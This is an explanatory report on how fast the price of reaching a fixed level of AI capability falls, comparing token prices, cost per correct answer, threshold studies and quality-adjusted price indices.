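# The falling cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability

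## What is being priced: tokens, tasks and repeated attempts

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Training the model is a large one-time expense, but running it afterward, which is called inference, also costs money with each use. In a talk titled *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, described two trends in the cost of inference. Models do better on many tasks when more money is spent on inference, and the price of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly.

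Falling prices matter to people who worry about misuse. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's computers, but only after they spend a fortune running it, few people can get that help. A year later, the same help may cost a tenth as much. Estimates of how fast such prices fall differ widely, partly because some researchers price a unit of text, while others price a finished answer or a correct one.

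### Tokens and list prices

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or short pieces of words. OpenAI, the company that makes GPT-4 and ChatGPT, gives a rule of thumb for English: a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Providers post a list price per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the user sends) and a higher rate for output (what the model writes). The bill for one request is then

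> cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

OpenAI's version of the formula has a third term for cached input, which is text that the provider processed for an earlier request and kept. OpenAI charges a much lower rate for this text.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Microsoft's *Introducing GPT-4 in Azure OpenAI Service* gave the same prices as 3 cents and 6 cents per thousand tokens. In November 2026 OpenAI listed its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 for input and $40 for output, so its output tokens still cost two-thirds as much as GPT-4's. Prices at the bottom of OpenAI's list have fallen much further. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, a hundredth of the price of GPT-6 Astra in the same family. The large price falls that researchers report come mostly from cheap models that can now do what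 only an expensive one could do before.

Some buyers pay less than list price. OpenAI cuts the token rates of several models by 30% for work that can wait two hours and by 40% for work that can wait eight. Cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra costs a twentieth of the normal input rate, which lowers the cost of repeated attempts at the same problem, though input is often a small part of the bill.

Tokens also differ between models, because each model family splits text differently. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on software that picks a model for each request, found that the small model Qwen-3.5-9B turned the same prompts into about twice as many input tokens as the GPT models did. At half the GPT models' price per input token, Qwen's input would therefore have cost about the same.

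### Why cheap tokens can make a dear answer

The length of a model's output affects cost more than how the model splits text into tokens. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, API users pay for these reasoning tokens as output, although they never see them. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) split the cost of test runs into input, reasoning and visible output, and found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the total.

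In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared what each model cost to run with its list price, defined as its input rate plus its output rate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, yet running all the tasks cost $643 on Gemini 3 Flash and $527 on GPT-5.2. A model with a lower list price can cost more to run if it writes more tokens. On one competition maths problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens at $14 per million, or about 1.4 cents, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote 12,335 tokens at $3 per million, or about 3.7 cents.

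The first version of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, by Chen and colleagues, found that the model with the lower list price cost more to use in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. A revised version, with twelve sets of tasks, puts the share at 32%. Excluding the cost of reasoning tokens eliminated 70% of the reversals in the first version. Buyers also cannot look up how many tokens a question will take, because the same model can use up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one run of a question as on another.

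These bills don't reflect whether the answers were right, and measuring cost per correct answer can change the ranking again. In *OckBench* (2025), a test of how economically models reason, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right. A much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. The small model therefore used about 540,000 tokens per correct answer and the large one 39,000, so the small model's tokens would have to cost about a fourteenth as much for its correct answers to cost the same. Long reasoning can also be worth its price. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times more per question than ordinary models, but made far fewer errors, on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems.

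### What "GPT-4 level" means

To measure how much cheaper a capability has become, researchers hold it fixed as a set score on a set test. The cost frontier is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches each score at a given date. GPT-4 is the usual reference point. Epoch AI recorded its scores as 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, 86% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 67% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Epoch AI priced GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens, a blended figure that assumes three input tokens for every output token.

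The choice of test matters a great deal. Claude 3 Haiku, a cheap model that the company Anthropic released in March 2024, equals GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and beats it on HumanEval with 77%, but manages only 71% on MMLU. Going by the science exam, then, GPT-4's level cost 50 cents per million tokens that month. Going by MMLU, the cheapest match in Epoch AI's data was still GPT-4 Turbo at $15. That is a thirtyfold disagreement about the price of "the same" capability, in the same month and from the same data. (The science exam also sets a low bar here. It offers four answers to each question, so guessing alone gets 25%.)

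Tests also leave out much of what real work involves. Their questions tend to be short and self-contained, and someone already knows the answers. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the price of fixed test scores but calls such tests "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market. A November 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, describes a trial of six models on real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of capabilities. Similarly, a model's high mark in a virology exam does not show that a person using it could grow a virus.

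### Asking many times

A score also depends on how hard the tester tried. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model after its training is over. People may write a better prompt, allow longer reasoning, or give the model tools and a scaffold, which is a surrounding program that feeds results back to it. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) points out that such methods typically raise both the chance of success and the cost.

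One simple method is to ask the model again. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so a second attempt at a problem differs from the first. Heavy sampling means making many attempts at one problem, from dozens to millions, and keeping the best. Good attempts may be rare, perhaps one in a thousand, so the method works only with a verifier, which is a test, program, model or person that tells correct attempts from incorrect ones.

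Software can check a formal proof line by line, so mathematics has excellent verifiers. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, reports the cost of attempts at problem 152 in the usual list of Paul Erdős's problems. Running ten attempts in parallel and stopping at the first accepted proof succeeded 87.5% of the time, at an average cost of $483. Running six attempts with a larger budget for each succeeded 94.2% of the time for $535.

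For other tasks, the verifier may be a person, who has to be paid. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image-editing models, adds about 28 cents to the cost of each attempt for someone to look at the picture for 20 seconds at $50 an hour. For a million attempts, that would be about $278,000, and cheaper tokens would not reduce it. The cost of checking an attempt probably varies among dangerous uses too. An attacker can try a break-in on a copy of the target system and see at once whether it works, whereas testing a recipe for a pathogen requires a laboratory.

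### The cost of one success

Erol and colleagues put cost and reliability into one number. Let *C* be the average cost of an attempt and *R* the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, the first one takes 1/*R* attempts on average, and so

> expected cost per success = *C* / *R*

When *R* is zero the result is infinite, and no budget helps.

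At list price, a request to GPT-6.2 Astra with 5,000 input tokens and 24,000 output tokens costs $1: 4 cents for the input and 96 cents for the output. If one attempt in 200 succeeds (an invented rate), each success costs $200 on average, but a buyer who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs to budget about $600. GPT-6.2 Sol's prices are a quarter of Astra's, so the same request costs 25 cents. If Sol succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each success costs $250 on average, which is more than with Astra.

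Erol and colleagues found that o3-mini, a reasoning model, can cost less or more to use than GPT-4o mini, an ordinary model with a lower price per token, depending on the task. They counted a human expert's fee wherever it was lower than the model's cost per success. On that basis, a problem from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, cost $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini. For adding two-digit numbers, o3-mini cost about twenty times as much as GPT-4o mini.

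The formula holds for one problem at a time. Applying it to the average success rate over a mixed set of problems underestimates the cost of solving them all. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and a model solves half the problems on 50% of attempts and the other half on 1%. The average success rate is 25.5%, which suggests a cost of about $4 per solved problem. Solving every problem would actually cost an average of $51 per problem, because the easy ones cost $2 each and the hard ones $100 each. *The Retry Tax* (2026) analyses how retries clear the easy tasks first, after which each further completion costs more than the average so far.

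*C* also depends on when the user gives up on an attempt. *h1* gives a hypothetical case in which an attempt succeeds for $1 with probability 0.8, succeeds for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after $100. If every attempt runs to its end, a success costs about $23 on average. If the user instead stops each attempt at $1 and starts again, the average is $1.25. Published costs for hard problems may therefore be well above what a careful user would need to spend.

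### Converting one rate of decline into another

Studies report falling prices by the quarter, by the year, as a multiple or as a halving time, which makes their figures look more different than they are. Roodman and Bye, for instance, estimate a fall of 47% a quarter. That leaves 53% of the price after one quarter and 0.53⁴, or about 8%, after four, which is roughly a thirteenfold fall in a year. The natural logarithm of that yearly multiple, about 2.5, is the log rate. Log rates add up over time, so two years at 2.5 make 5. The number of years a given fall takes is the logarithm of its multiple divided by the log rate.

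| Fall in one year | Price left after a year | Log rate | Time to halve | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 16 months | 4.5 years |
| Tenfold | 10% | 2.30 | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Thirteenfold | 8% | 2.56 | 3.2 months | 11 months |
| Hundredfold | 1% | 4.61 | 1.8 months | 6 months |

### A million dollars, and who has it

If a model can do something dangerous only once in a million attempts, and each attempt costs $1, the capability exists at an average cost of $1 million per success. Does that price protect anyone, and for how long?

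Whether a capability is affordable depends on the buyer. The rest of this report uses two budgets as reference points, $1,000 for an individual and $100,000 for a small group. Both figures were chosen for this report, not taken from a study, and some individuals could spend far more. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, $1,000 buys 25 million output tokens, or a thousand of the $1 attempts above. The million-dollar capability costs ten times the group's budget and a thousand times the individual's, but a government or a large company could buy it on the day it becomes available.

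Cheaper tokens would close those gaps by lowering *C*, and a better model could close them by raising *R*, perhaps much more abruptly. If the next model succeeds once in a thousand attempts at the same $1 each, the price of a success drops from $1 million to $1,000 with no change in token prices.

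## Studies of price lists: the cost of a million tokens at a fixed level

Most estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper start from price lists, since anyone can look up what a provider charges for a million tokens. Researchers combine those prices with test scores in two main ways. Some track the lowest price of any model that reaches a set score. Others build a price index from all the models on sale, much as a statistical agency does for computers. Studies that track the lowest price have mostly found it falling at least fivefold a year, whereas the indices of the whole market have mostly fallen by 30% to 60% a year.

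### The cheapest model at a fixed score

In 2025 Epoch AI combined prices and test scores from its own database with those of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its researchers used a threshold method, which has three steps:

1. Pick a test and a score on it, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, the science exam.
2. Go through the models in order of release, and keep each one that reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model that did.
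3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the kept prices against their dates.

The slope of the line gives the log rate, and a straight line means the price falls by the same factor every year. Epoch AI counted a price cut on an existing model as a new entry. For models that anyone can download and host, it generally took the median price across hosting companies.

At GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, six models make up the trend:

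| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls from $53 to 8 cents in 21 months, or 40-fold a year. The actual prices fell much less smoothly. The lowest price dropped twelvefold in the week between the releases of Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku. After May 2024, the lowest price barely changed for seven months. Comparing only the first price with the last gives a fall of 27-fold a year.

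Small differences in scoring can move these steps. Claude 3 Haiku only just matches GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI had no score for the original GPT-4, so it used the score of a June 2023 version. When Epoch AI compared 33 of its own results on the exam with Artificial Analysis's, they differed by 2.9 percentage points on average. A difference of that size would have mattered little here, because two months after Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4's score by six points at a quarter of Haiku's price.

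### Ninefold a year or 900-fold

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on six tests: GPQA Diamond, MMLU, HumanEval, two sets of maths problems, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. On each test it set a threshold wherever a new model had beaten all earlier ones. Its data contain 21 price trends. Prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

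The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU fell at a rate near the slow end of the range, from $2.00 per million tokens in March 2023 to 7 cents in October 2024. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell at a rate at the fast end, from $7.50 when GPT-4o came out in May 2024 to 12 cents seven months later, when Microsoft released the small model Phi 4. That is a 62-fold fall. The yearly figure of roughly 900-fold is an extrapolation, made by extending the line through four prices to a full year.

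Epoch AI warned that the fastest price declines had all come in the most recent year and might not persist. When its researchers excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Shorter trends are noisier, which may explain some of the rise, but the rate also rose for capability levels that models had first reached before 2024. Epoch AI took this as a sign that price declines had sped up in general.

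The 21 trends are not fully independent, because they draw on only 36 distinct prices and Phi 4 is the last point in nine of them. If Phi 4 was better at these tests than at other work, all nine trends are too steep. Epoch AI cautioned that developers may accidentally train on test questions or use their knowledge of a test to guide training, and thought this had become more common since 2024.

The method also leaves out time in which nothing gets cheaper. At GPT-4's level on HumanEval, the lowest price reached 10 cents per million tokens in July 2024, and the data, which run to February 2025, include no cheaper model. The trend stops in July, and the price fell 78-fold a year from the first price to the last. Including the seven flat months lowers the rate to 23-fold a year.

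Prices measured by different tests can converge even after differing widely. In March 2024, GPT-4's level cost thirty times as much when measured by MMLU as by GPQA Diamond. By February 2025, the lowest price was 18 cents on MMLU and 12 cents on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) cautiously described the overall fall as more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It added that if the trends hold, any capability that exists today will soon be very cheap.

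An older figure that still circulates comes from Stanford HAI's yearly survey, *AI Index 2025* (2025). The price of matching GPT-3.5's 64.8% on MMLU fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Stanford's summary gives the period as "approximately 18 months", which would mean a fall of over 40-fold a year, but the two dates are 23 months apart, so the rate is about 20-fold a year. (The trade outlet PYMNTS, in *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, repeated the figure in 2026 as a fall over "about two years".) Both of Stanford's prices also appear in Epoch AI's table, so its figure is not separate evidence. The rate also depends heavily on the start date. The first tenfold drop came when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2 in March 2023, and counting from there, the price fell about eightfold a year.

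### Two kinds of price index

A statistical agency wants one number for prices across a whole market, so it can't rely on the price of the cheapest product that passes a test. It can't just average prices either, because this year's products are better than last year's. Economists have two standard ways of measuring prices across a market while its products improve.

A matched-model index compares each product's current price only with its own earlier price. To measure the change from January to February, a statistician averages the price changes of all models on sale in both months. A new model has no earlier price, so it counts only from its second month. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses this method for software in its consumer price index.

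A matched-model index works badly when improvements come through new products. Suppose an AI model sells for $10, and a new one that does the same work is released at $1. If the old model's price stays at $10, the index doesn't change. Economists had the same problem with microprocessors after chip makers stopped cutting the posted prices of chips already on sale.

A hedonic index puts a price on quality instead. The statistician collects the prices of all listings (one model on one provider's price list) over several months and fits a regression:

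> log *p*(*e*, *t*) = *α* + *β* × *θ*(*e*) + *δ*(*t*) + *ε*(*e*, *t*)

- *p*(*e*, *t*) is the price of listing *e* in month *t*, and *α* is a constant.
- *θ*(*e*) is the model's estimated capability.
- *β* is the going rate for capability. If it is 0.56, a model that is one standard deviation more capable costs *e*^0.56, or 1.75 times, as much.
- *δ*(*t*) is the month effect, which raises or lowers the price of every listing in that month, whatever its capability. The index follows the change in *δ*.
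- *ε*(*e*, *t*) is whatever part of a price the other terms fail to explain.

It follows that the index changes from one month to the next by

> change in average log price − *β* × change in average capability

Suppose the average price stays the same for a year while the average model gets one standard deviation more capable. With *β* at 0.56, the index falls by 0.56 in logs, or 43%, although no provider has cut a price.

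### An index for AI

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built both kinds of index for AI models that handle text and code. The data are 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, nearly all recovered from archived web pages. Every price is an average of the input and output token prices, weighted three to one toward input, as in Epoch AI's study.

Measuring capability was harder, because no test covers every model. Zhu borrowed a technique from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. If *s* is a model's score on a test, as a proportion, then

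> log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a* × (*θ* − *d*) + error

Here *d* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu fitted the formula to 4,605 scores on 64 tests to estimate a single capability number, *θ*, for each model. Ten of the tests serve as anchors, because enough older and newer models have taken them to put both groups on one scale. About 500 models have both a capability estimate and a price.

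From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell at a log rate of 0.07 a year, or about 7%. The hedonic index fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or 40%. The average list price rose slightly, at a log rate of 0.07 a year, so all of the quality-adjusted fall came from the models on sale getting better.

In the first version of the paper, Zhu reported a faster fall, 0.73. That version included data through August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages. The change of source replaced almost the whole sample, removing 286 of July's 295 listings. Yet among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median price change was zero. Zhu therefore dropped August from the November 2026 revision.

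Most of the fall came in three months of 2025. February and September account for half of it, and May for another 14%. In each of those months, new models moved the index and existing listings barely affected it. Zhu attributes 43% of September's drop to a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, and 34% of February's to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap reasoning model from a Chinese company. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so Zhu could not establish a fall in those seven months. Starting the count one month later, after February's drop, lowers the rate to 0.43. A rate that depends on two or three releases is a poor basis for a forecast, and Zhu does not make one.

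### How far the rate depends on the scale

The capability numbers are estimates, and some are very rough. Errors in them affect *β* and therefore the whole index. Zhu tried three ways of handling the errors, each with and without six anchor tests that had failed a check described below. The log rates, with 95% intervals, were:

| Treatment of errors in capability | All ten anchors | Without the six |
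|---|---|---|
| Random draws from each model's plausible range | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Uncertain estimates pulled toward the average for models that entered in the same month | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Zhu committed to the random draws before seeing the results, so 0.51 is the headline rate. Because the draws ignore prices, they weaken the measured link between price and capability, which makes 0.51 the lowest of the three rates that use all ten anchors. Zhu does not claim to know which treatment is right. Across all six versions, the rate ranges from 0.34 to 0.89, a fall of 29% to 59% a year.

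Zhu checked the anchors for contamination, which happens when a model has seen a test's questions in training and so scores higher than it should. Zhu looked for tests on which models from different years with the same overall capability scored differently. Six of the nine anchors with enough data showed this pattern.

Removing those six anchors hardly changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation is 0.998), but it made the index fall much more slowly. When capability is treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much with all ten anchors and 1.6 times as much without the six. The average model improved by about the same amount on both scales, but each step of improvement was worth less money without the six. A hedonic index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, and Zhu's check showed that those distances are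 fragile.

The six suspect tests include MMLU, which Stanford used for its GPT-3.5 figure, and GPQA Diamond, which Epoch AI used for its 40-fold figure for GPT-4. If the questions were in newer models' training data, those models would pass old thresholds too easily, and threshold studies would overstate the fall in price. Zhu's evidence is only suggestive, because models from different years differ in more than their exposure to the questions. A better test would compare models from before and after a benchmark's publication, but Zhu could not do this for seven of the ten anchors, which are older than nearly every model in the data.

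### The OECD's index

The OECD's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) identified the models with the best trade-off between price and performance each month, and called them the AI Economic Frontier. On average, cheaper and better models replaced 30% of those at the frontier every month. The paper's quality-adjusted price index fell by 80% in two years. Zhu dates the fall more exactly, from March 2023 to January 2025, which makes a log rate of 0.88, or 58% a year.

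That index mixes several kinds of AI, which makes "quality" hard to define. The OECD's *AIKoD data* documentation rates speech transcription by the share of words a model gets wrong, and image generators by a rating from Artificial Analysis. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the quality-adjusted price of language models alone fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. That is a log rate of about 0.7 a year, which means the price roughly halved each year.

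### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall in a year | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median trend | Cheapest model at a fixed score | November 2021 to February 2025 | 50-fold (98%) | 3.9 |
| Stanford HAI | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's MMLU score | November 2022 to October 2024 | 20-fold (95%) | 3.0 |
| André and colleagues | Several kinds of AI, adjusted for quality | March 2023 to January 2025 | 58% | 0.88 |
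| OECD, 2026 brief | Language models, adjusted for quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | About 50% | 0.7 |
| Zhu, hedonic | All listings, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 0.51 |
| Zhu, matched models | Each listing against its own past price | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 0.07 |

André and colleagues covered nearly the same months as most of Epoch AI's trends but found a far smaller fall, and the method used affects the result. If ten models of equal capability each cost $10 and an eleventh is then listed at 10 cents, the cheapest price falls a hundredfold. In an index that counts all listings equally, the average log price falls by only 0.42, equivalent to a 34% fall in price, because ten of the eleven models still cost $10.

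Which of these numbers is more useful depends on the buyer. Someone who wants a particular job done and doesn't care who sells it pays 10 cents. But the ten models that cost more may still find customers because they are better in ways the test doesn't measure. If so, the cheap model isn't equivalent, and the hundredfold fall in price is partly an artefact of the test.

Zhu's index also weights all models equally, regardless of how much people use them. Zhu had 2025 usage data for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. With equal weights, a hedonic index of those models fell at a log rate of 1.94, or sevenfold a year. Weighting each model by its tokens raised the log rate to 3.07 (interval 1.70 to 4.06), or about 21-fold a year. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, and Zhu used a simpler estimator for it. But the weighted result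 is close to what threshold studies report, and it suggests that buyers moved quickly to models that had become cheap.

Method can't explain the whole difference, though. Zhu also used the index's data to measure something close to Epoch AI's thresholds. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price fell 37% a year until July 2026 (a log rate of 0.46). Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell 57% a year (a log rate of 0.84), though that figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's slowest trend had a log rate of about 2.2. So the lowest price for these levels fell much more slowly in 2025 and 2026 than the lowest price for Epoch AI's levels had in 2023 and 2024.

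One likely reason is that prices were already low. Phi 4 cost 12 cents in December 2024, and GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond had stopped getting much cheaper half a year before. Epoch AI's trends also begin when a model sets a record, which is when its level of performance costs the most. Zhu's thresholds sit at the middle and upper quarter of the market, where competition may already have caused most of the fall in prices. A dangerous capability would probably appear first in one of the most capable models, at its launch price. Epoch AI's trends are therefore the closer comparison for the capability's early years, and a slower rate is more plausible once the price is down to cents.

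Sorting models by price, by contrast, does little to measure the cost of any fixed capability. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, divided 62 list prices into tiers and found that prices halved in 1.10 years in the cheapest tier, under 50 cents per million input tokens, and in 1.55 years in the middle tier. Flagship models above $5 showed no clear trend. But a model that gets much cheaper drops out of its tier, so the trends within tiers miss some of the fall. In the two cheaper tiers, time explains only 19% and 31% of the variation in prices.

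### What price lists leave out

The most important thing token prices leave out is the number of tokens a task takes. The OECD warns that AI agents, which carry out long tasks step by step, use so many tokens that the cost of using AI may rise even as token prices fall. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 study because of their heavy token use. For six trends, it could also estimate the cost of running the test, which fell at a similar rate to the price per token. The largest gap was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the test fell 200-fold.

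Zhu also tried to build an index per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. Of the three variants, one rises at 0.31 a year, one rises at 0.79 and one falls at 0.48, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months, so the index misses any change in a model's token use after its release. Zhu withdrew the per-task finding of the first version and now concludes that the data do not establish a decline.

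Epoch AI's 2026 study of cost per task found a fall of about thirteenfold a year. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a score in that study. Without most of the cheapest models, Zhu's index can't be used to measure how fast the lowest cost fell, so it is not evidence against Epoch AI's finding.

Zhu's index also omits discounts, including the unpublished prices that large customers negotiate. The prices buyers actually paid fell faster than the index if discounts grew between 2025 and 2026, and more slowly if they shrank. Even the list price can be ambiguous. Zhu describes one model that, at its release, had a discounted launch price from its developer, another price recorded by an aggregator, and others from resellers.

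A provider's prices may also differ from its costs, since it may sell below cost to win customers or far above cost while it has no rivals. Epoch AI thought that thinner profit margins might explain some of the fall in prices but found no clear evidence for it. Du argues that OpenAI's early reasoning models were expensive because of market power, since DeepSeek-R1 launched at 55 cents per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. This argument depends on DeepSeek having made money at 55 cents, which we can't tell from the price alone. Buyers still benefit from a subsidised price, but only while the provider keeps it.

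## Studies of whole test runs: the cost of a completed task

Token prices became a poor guide to the cost of a task after reasoning models began to arrive in late 2024, because these models produce long outputs. Researchers therefore started to measure the cost of whole test runs.

These studies run a model on a test, count the tokens it uses, and multiply the counts by the model's prices at the time. Dividing the total by the number of questions gives the cost per task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, uses the term "expenditure at fixed score" for the least a user must spend for a model to reach a set score. This figure exists only for models that can reach the score.

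Most estimates of how fast the cost of a completed task falls lie between threefold and 75-fold a year, a narrower range than the ninefold to 900-fold that Epoch AI found for token prices in 2025. Part of the spread arises because a level of performance gets cheaper much faster when it is new than two years later.

### The cost of a correct answer over time

Erol and colleagues tracked cost-of-pass, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. They ran ten models on six sets of problems, ranging from two-digit addition to competition maths. For each problem, they found the lowest cost of getting a correct answer at each date from May 2024 to February 2025, with a human expert as one of the options. They then averaged these costs over each set.

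To measure the trend, they fitted a curve that falls toward a floor:

> average cost = *a* × *e*^(−*bt*) + *c*

Here *t* is the number of months since the first model's release and *c* is the floor. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the part of the cost above the floor halved every 2.6 months, which would be a 24-fold drop in a year. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, it halved every 7.1 months, which would be about a threefold drop in a year. Both yearly rates are extrapolated from nine months of data. On the other four sets, the cost typically dropped sharply with the earliest models and then levelled off.

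The AIME figure may be so much slower because the average cost includes a human expert's fee for the problems models can't solve. Suppose an expert charges $20 a problem, and models can solve 85% of the problems for 10 cents each but can't solve the rest. The average cost is then about $3.09, of which $3 is the expert's fee. If the models become ten times cheaper, the average falls only to $3.01. On a hard test, then, the trend mostly reflects how many problems models can solve, and it can hide a large fall in the cost of the problems they already solve.

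Reasoning models reduced costs most on the maths competitions, despite their long answers. At the end of the period, the lowest cost-of-pass was 81% lower on the AIME and 74% lower on MATH-500 than it would have been without these models.

Erol and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which a user runs a model several times and takes the most common answer. With three or four votes, voting did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of the six sets. Voting needs no verifier, but the user pays for every vote, even when the first answer was right.

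### Halving times on unusual coding tasks

Competition maths is a common target for AI developers, so its costs may fall unusually fast. WeirdML is a set of 19 deliberately odd machine-learning problems. A model writes a program, sees how well it worked, and can revise it, over five rounds in all. In the summer of 2025, the benchmark's developer ran the major models of the previous two years. For each accuracy level from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points, the developer found which model reached it most cheaply at each date.

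The developer then set each level's cost to 1 on the date a model first reached it, and fitted a single line through all the levels. The cost halved about every two months, a 65-fold drop per year. The estimate depends heavily on how the line is fitted. An ordinary regression, which treats all the scatter as noise in the costs, gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 33-fold drop per year. Treating it all as noise in the dates gives 1.7 months, or about 146-fold. A similar analysis of Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, found halving times between 1 and 2.4 months, though with only about a year of data.

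Costs at GPT-4's level fell more slowly than the fitted line. In June 2023 GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per WeirdML task. Two years later Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), got the same score for 0.14 cents. The cost fell about 430-fold, or 21-fold a year, whereas halving every two months would have cut it about 4,000-fold over the two years. One likely reason is that the fit includes data from every level's first months, but second-year data from only the oldest levels.

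The steep fall in those first months depends partly on the order in which companies release their models. If a company releases a large model one day and a small one with the same score the next, the cost of that score drops sharply in a day, whereas no drop would appear if it released both together. The analysis also applied 2025 prices to older models, which could understate the original cost of running open-weight models that had since become cheaper to rent.

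### Cheaper scores and dearer records

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied Epoch AI's token counts by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They used three tests: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software. For each test they fitted

> log(cost of the run) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *β*₂ × *t* + error

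where *s* is the model's score and *t* is time in years. The coefficient *β*₂ gives the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. Their main results come from "best-value" models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
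| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year. The SWE-bench result rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in cost. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

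They give three reasons why their rates are lower than those in Epoch AI's 2025 study. They counted tokens, so longer answers offset some of the fall in token prices. They also began in 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and fitted their trends to many more models.

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on each test rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. These trends are rough because only five to seven models set records on each test. They are compatible with falling costs at a fixed score, since each new record is a harder score to reach.

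Suppose the cost of any given score falls tenfold a year, and each year's new record takes 100 times as much computation as the last one:

| | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1 (record) | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Year 2 | $0.10 | $10 (record) | Out of reach |
| Year 3 | $0.01 | $1 | $100 (record) |

Each score gets ten times cheaper every year, while the price of the highest score so far rises from $1 to $10 to $100. Someone who always wants the best model therefore pays more every year, even though someone who needs only score A pays less. Score C takes two years to fall to score A's starting price of $1, which it reaches in year 5.

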